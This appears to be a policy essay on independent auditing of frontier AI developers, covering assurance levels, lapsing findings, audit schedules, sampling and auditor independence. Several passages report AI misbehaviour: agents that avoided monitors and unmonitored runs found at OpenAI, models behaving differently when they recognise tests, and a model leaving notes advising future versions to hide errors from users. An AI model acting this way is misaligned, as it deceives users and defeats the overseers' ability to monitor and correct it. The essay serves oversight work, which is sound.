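| Level | Length and access | What auditors still take on trust | Cost |
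|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | That the parts they sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
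| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

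At the first level, auditors might report after three weeks that they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would not know whether the company had a more capable model that it hadn't mentioned. At the second level, they would rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a determined company could still hide a training run. At the third level, auditors would look for hidden runs by accounting for the company's computing power. The fourth level is meant to withstand a well-funded attempt to cheat, and governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

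In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable immediately. They expected the second by mid-2026 and thought the third and fourth might be possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon. They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Some recent arrangements go beyond the first level. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, office space, company computers and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says this access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. By access alone, this seems to reach at least the second level. But the third level also requires several auditors, a multi-year commitment and authority to examine anything,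 and a six-person team cannot provide all of that.

### Findings that lapse

Readers of an ordinary audit report know its date but have to guess how long its findings will stay true. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If a condition stopped holding, the finding would be automatically downgraded until someone rechecked it.

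Suppose auditors find that a filter blocks 98 percent of their attempts to get help with a biological weapon. They might attach these conditions:

- the company is still using the same model and the same version of the filter;
- every customer's questions still pass through the filter;
- the model has no new tools;
- nobody has published a better method of getting past such filters;
- fewer than 90 days have passed.

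If the company gives the model a new search tool, the finding lapses, even if the filter still works. The fourth condition concerns events outside the company, so somebody at the audit firm has to follow the research. The time limit covers gradual changes and changes nobody noticed.

It is difficult to decide which changes should cancel an audit finding. If every new line of instructions does, the regulator will get so many notices that it will soon stop reading them. A rule that counts only new models would leave findings in force after other changes that should have cancelled them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which changes should count. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it may repeat its attack tests periodically or after changes to infrastructure, code or threats, which leaves the company to decide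 when to retest.

Auditors could estimate how often changes matter by recording the result each time they re-examine a system. If they re-examined a filter after each of 40 changes to a model's standing instructions and got the same result every time, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 7 percent of such changes affect the result. That rate may be low enough for a filter on rude language, but it is probably too high for one on biological weapons.

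Different parts of a company also need different audit schedules. The proposal combines deep reviews of slow-moving areas such as governance once or twice a year, reviews triggered by events such as a new release or an incident, and automated monitoring of constantly changing settings. If changes that matter to a particular safeguard came every two weeks on average, the formula used earlier for inspection results implies that a yearly audit would be valid about 4 percent of the time. A daily automated test would raise this to about 96 percent, but only for what the test measures.

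### An audit design for one developer

A hypothetical developer releases a major model every three months. It changes the instructions, filters or tools around its models 200 times a quarter, and its staff use unreleased models as agents. Twelve auditors from a private firm work there, and four government officials oversee them. These numbers and the limits in the table are invented.

| What to check | When | What makes the last result lapse |
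|---|---|---|
| Whether monitors cover every training run and internal agent | Continuously | A run or agent goes unmonitored for more than 24 hours |
| What a new model can do | Before wide internal use, and again before release | A new version, a new tool or a better testing method |
| Filters and other safeguards | Automated tests daily; human attackers after each major change | A looser setting, a way around the filter, or 90 days |
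| How staff handle monitoring alerts | A random sample every month | The auditors disagree with more than 1 percent of the decisions |
| Security of model weights | Twice a year | A break-in, a new data center or a change in who has access |
| Governance and safety culture | Once a year, with random interviews every quarter | A serious incident, a new head of safety, or a complaint of retaliation |

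The random checks are meant to catch bad judgment by the company's staff. Suppose staff close 10,000 alerts a month as harmless and the auditors reread 300 of them, chosen at random. If staff wrongly closed 1 percent of the alerts, the auditors have about a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one mistake, but if the error rate is 0.1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent. The auditors should therefore also review the alerts that look most serious.

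The same method works for changes. The company might label 10 of its 200 changes as major and the other 190 as minor. If 10 of those 190 were really major, auditors who examined 40 of the 190 at random would have about a 91 percent chance of picking at least one mislabeled change, but they would still have to recognize it as major.

The developer sends the regulator four sets of raw records every day: a log of the models and settings in use, a record of which jobs used the developer's computing power, a record of which jobs were monitored, and a list of alerts with the time and reason each was closed. The regulator can use these to calculate its own indicators and compare them between developers. Model weights, customers' conversations and training methods stay with the developer, and officials who need to read the conversation behind an alert do so on the developer's premises.

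The records are most useful when compared. If the company reports that monitors covered all 50 of its training runs but the computing records show 51, someone has to explain the extra one. If it was an unmonitored run like those METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI, the auditors would hear about it within a day or so. But the records would show nothing wrong if a monitor was running and an agent knew how to avoid it. METR and Redwood found that kind of gap too, and finding it took people who were trying to get past the monitors, so the audit design also needs a stress test of the monitors at least once a year.

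When something looks wrong, any auditor may question the company's safety staff, who have two working days to answer. If the answer is poor, the lead auditor writes to the board and the regulator at the same time, and the company can't delay the letter. A named official then has five days to decide whether to restrict the model and must record the reasons. In an emergency, an auditor skips the first steps and calls the regulator. Employees may go directly to an auditor or the regulator. Only the official can order a restriction, so a private firm never holds that power.

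At $400,000 each, the 16 people would cost $6.4 million a year. That is about 1.3 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the state laws, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

### Government inspectors or private auditors

The best argument for government inspectors is that they have legal powers and don't depend on the developer for business. They can also see classified intelligence about threats. OpenAI wrote in its proposal for a federal law that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. By May 2026, the US government's testing center had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models under voluntary agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

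But politicians can put pressure on public inspectors. Tom's Hardware also reports that one director of the center, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic equity to take the job and was pushed out after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's staff now informally report to a White House office, although the center belongs to the Commerce Department. Tech Policy Press raises the separate concern that the center's evaluations are not independent of the industry.

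The main argument for private auditors is that they can pay more and adapt faster. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers who chose to join would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that insurers can't easily cover catastrophic AI risks today because they have no trusted outside assessment to rely on.

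Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to get certified, but a certified company then has less to lose if its safeguards fail. A lenient certifier could therefore leave the public worse off than no certifier would. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut can approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates help a developer in court but don't shield it completely. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.

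Both sides must deal with the problem seen in Gujarat, where companies chose and paid their auditors. The same problem could arise with Accenture, the first firm Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accounting rules often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15 percent, and there may not be that many.

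It seems best to combine private and government auditing. Private firms would do most of the technical work, while the government would assign them, pay them from a fee on developers, and repeat a random share of their checks. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Several governments would choose its board, which would make it harder for any one government or company to control. The government would also have to set minimum standards, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes for developers' safety frameworks. Otherwise auditors could only check whether a company had followed its own rules, however weak those were.

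### Permanent staff or visits

Some writers on AI policy have suggested stationing government inspectors at AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors. Peter Wills has argued for something closer to bank supervision, with officials who follow one company closely and can delay or undo the release of a model. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for three to six frontier developers would require 45 to 120 people in total. Bank supervisors don't all work in the banks' offices, and since a developer's important records are digital, the inspectors' access to its systems probably matters more than where they work.

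Under the arrangements announced in autumn 2026, the evaluators on site at AI developers are private and were invited by the companies. No government inspectors are stationed there. Anthropic and other developers had signed a voluntary White House accord in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

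The terms for publishing findings differ a good deal. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for Apollo, which is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

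Apollo can also talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and none of the four organizations can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said interviewing employees is important because they can point out what outside researchers have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

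These terms fall short of what evaluators had asked for in September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes an open letter in which a coalition including METR and AVERI asked for the same access as the company's own assessors, direct contact with the board, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation.

Resident inspectors hear about changes early and learn which employees to ask. Visiting inspectors cost less and are less likely to get used to a problem or grow too friendly with the people they inspect. A developer that changes something important every two weeks seems to need resident inspectors, but the Davis-Besse and Southwest cases are good reasons not to rely on them alone. In the design above, people from outside the resident team should carry out the random checks and the stress test, and resident inspectors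 should move to another company every few years.

### Fixed measures or freedom to investigate

OpenAI's agreements include examples of both approaches. Apollo will assess four claims set out in advance: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and choose its own priorities.

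With fixed questions, a developer knows what it must show, readers can compare companies, and auditors can't quietly drop a question because the answer was awkward. Companies suffer when there are no stated criteria. In June 2026, Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the US government was holding back models without anyone, including the government, knowing what a developer had to do to get approval.

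But a developer can learn to satisfy fixed questions. The questions also reflect what people worried about when they wrote them, and most standards committees meet too rarely to keep up with changes in AI. An auditor who is free to investigate can follow up an odd entry in a log. FAA inspectors auditing Boeing found many violations of familiar kinds but missed the process that led to the blowout.

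A regulator could require a small set of fixed tests and reserve perhaps a third of the auditors' time for questions they choose. Each fixed test would have a retirement date. Before dropping one, the auditors would run the old and new tests on the same model, so that differences caused by the new test would not be mistaken for changes in safety.

### Expertise, secrets and tests that models recognize

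There may not be enough qualified people to audit AI developers. Many experts work for the developers or own shares in them, and excluding them all would leave few auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, but that other specialists could take part if they disclose their shares. They also suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work. Money is becoming less of an obstacle for some evaluators, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Trust may be harder to get, as *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

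Companies could do more of the checking themselves. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine how a developer could set up an internal audit department to oversee catastrophic risks. The department would have expert staff and could start quickly, but its employees would depend on the company for their pay. Outsiders could save time by checking a random sample of the department's work, and could rely more on the rest if the sample proved sound.

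Six people at a large developer will miss a lot even with excellent access. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* expected such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. Auditors therefore have good reason to automate the routine checks and choose the rest at random, because if they read whatever the company sends first, the company decides what they examine.

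The risk of theft is a more serious objection, because everyone with access to a developer's systems is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's computers and not moving the model weights. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets a developer and an evaluator run an evaluation without seeing each other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The daily logs in the design above would also interest a rival or a foreign government, so the regulator would need security as good as the developer's.

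The hardest objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo and OpenAI found this in earlier research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has also reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users. An auditor who only ran formal tests on the finished model might learn little about either problem.

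Auditors can compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its ordinary work and with earlier versions from the same training run. A large difference would be a reason to withdraw any finding that rests on the tests alone. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the records contain only the misbehavior that a person or monitor could recognize.
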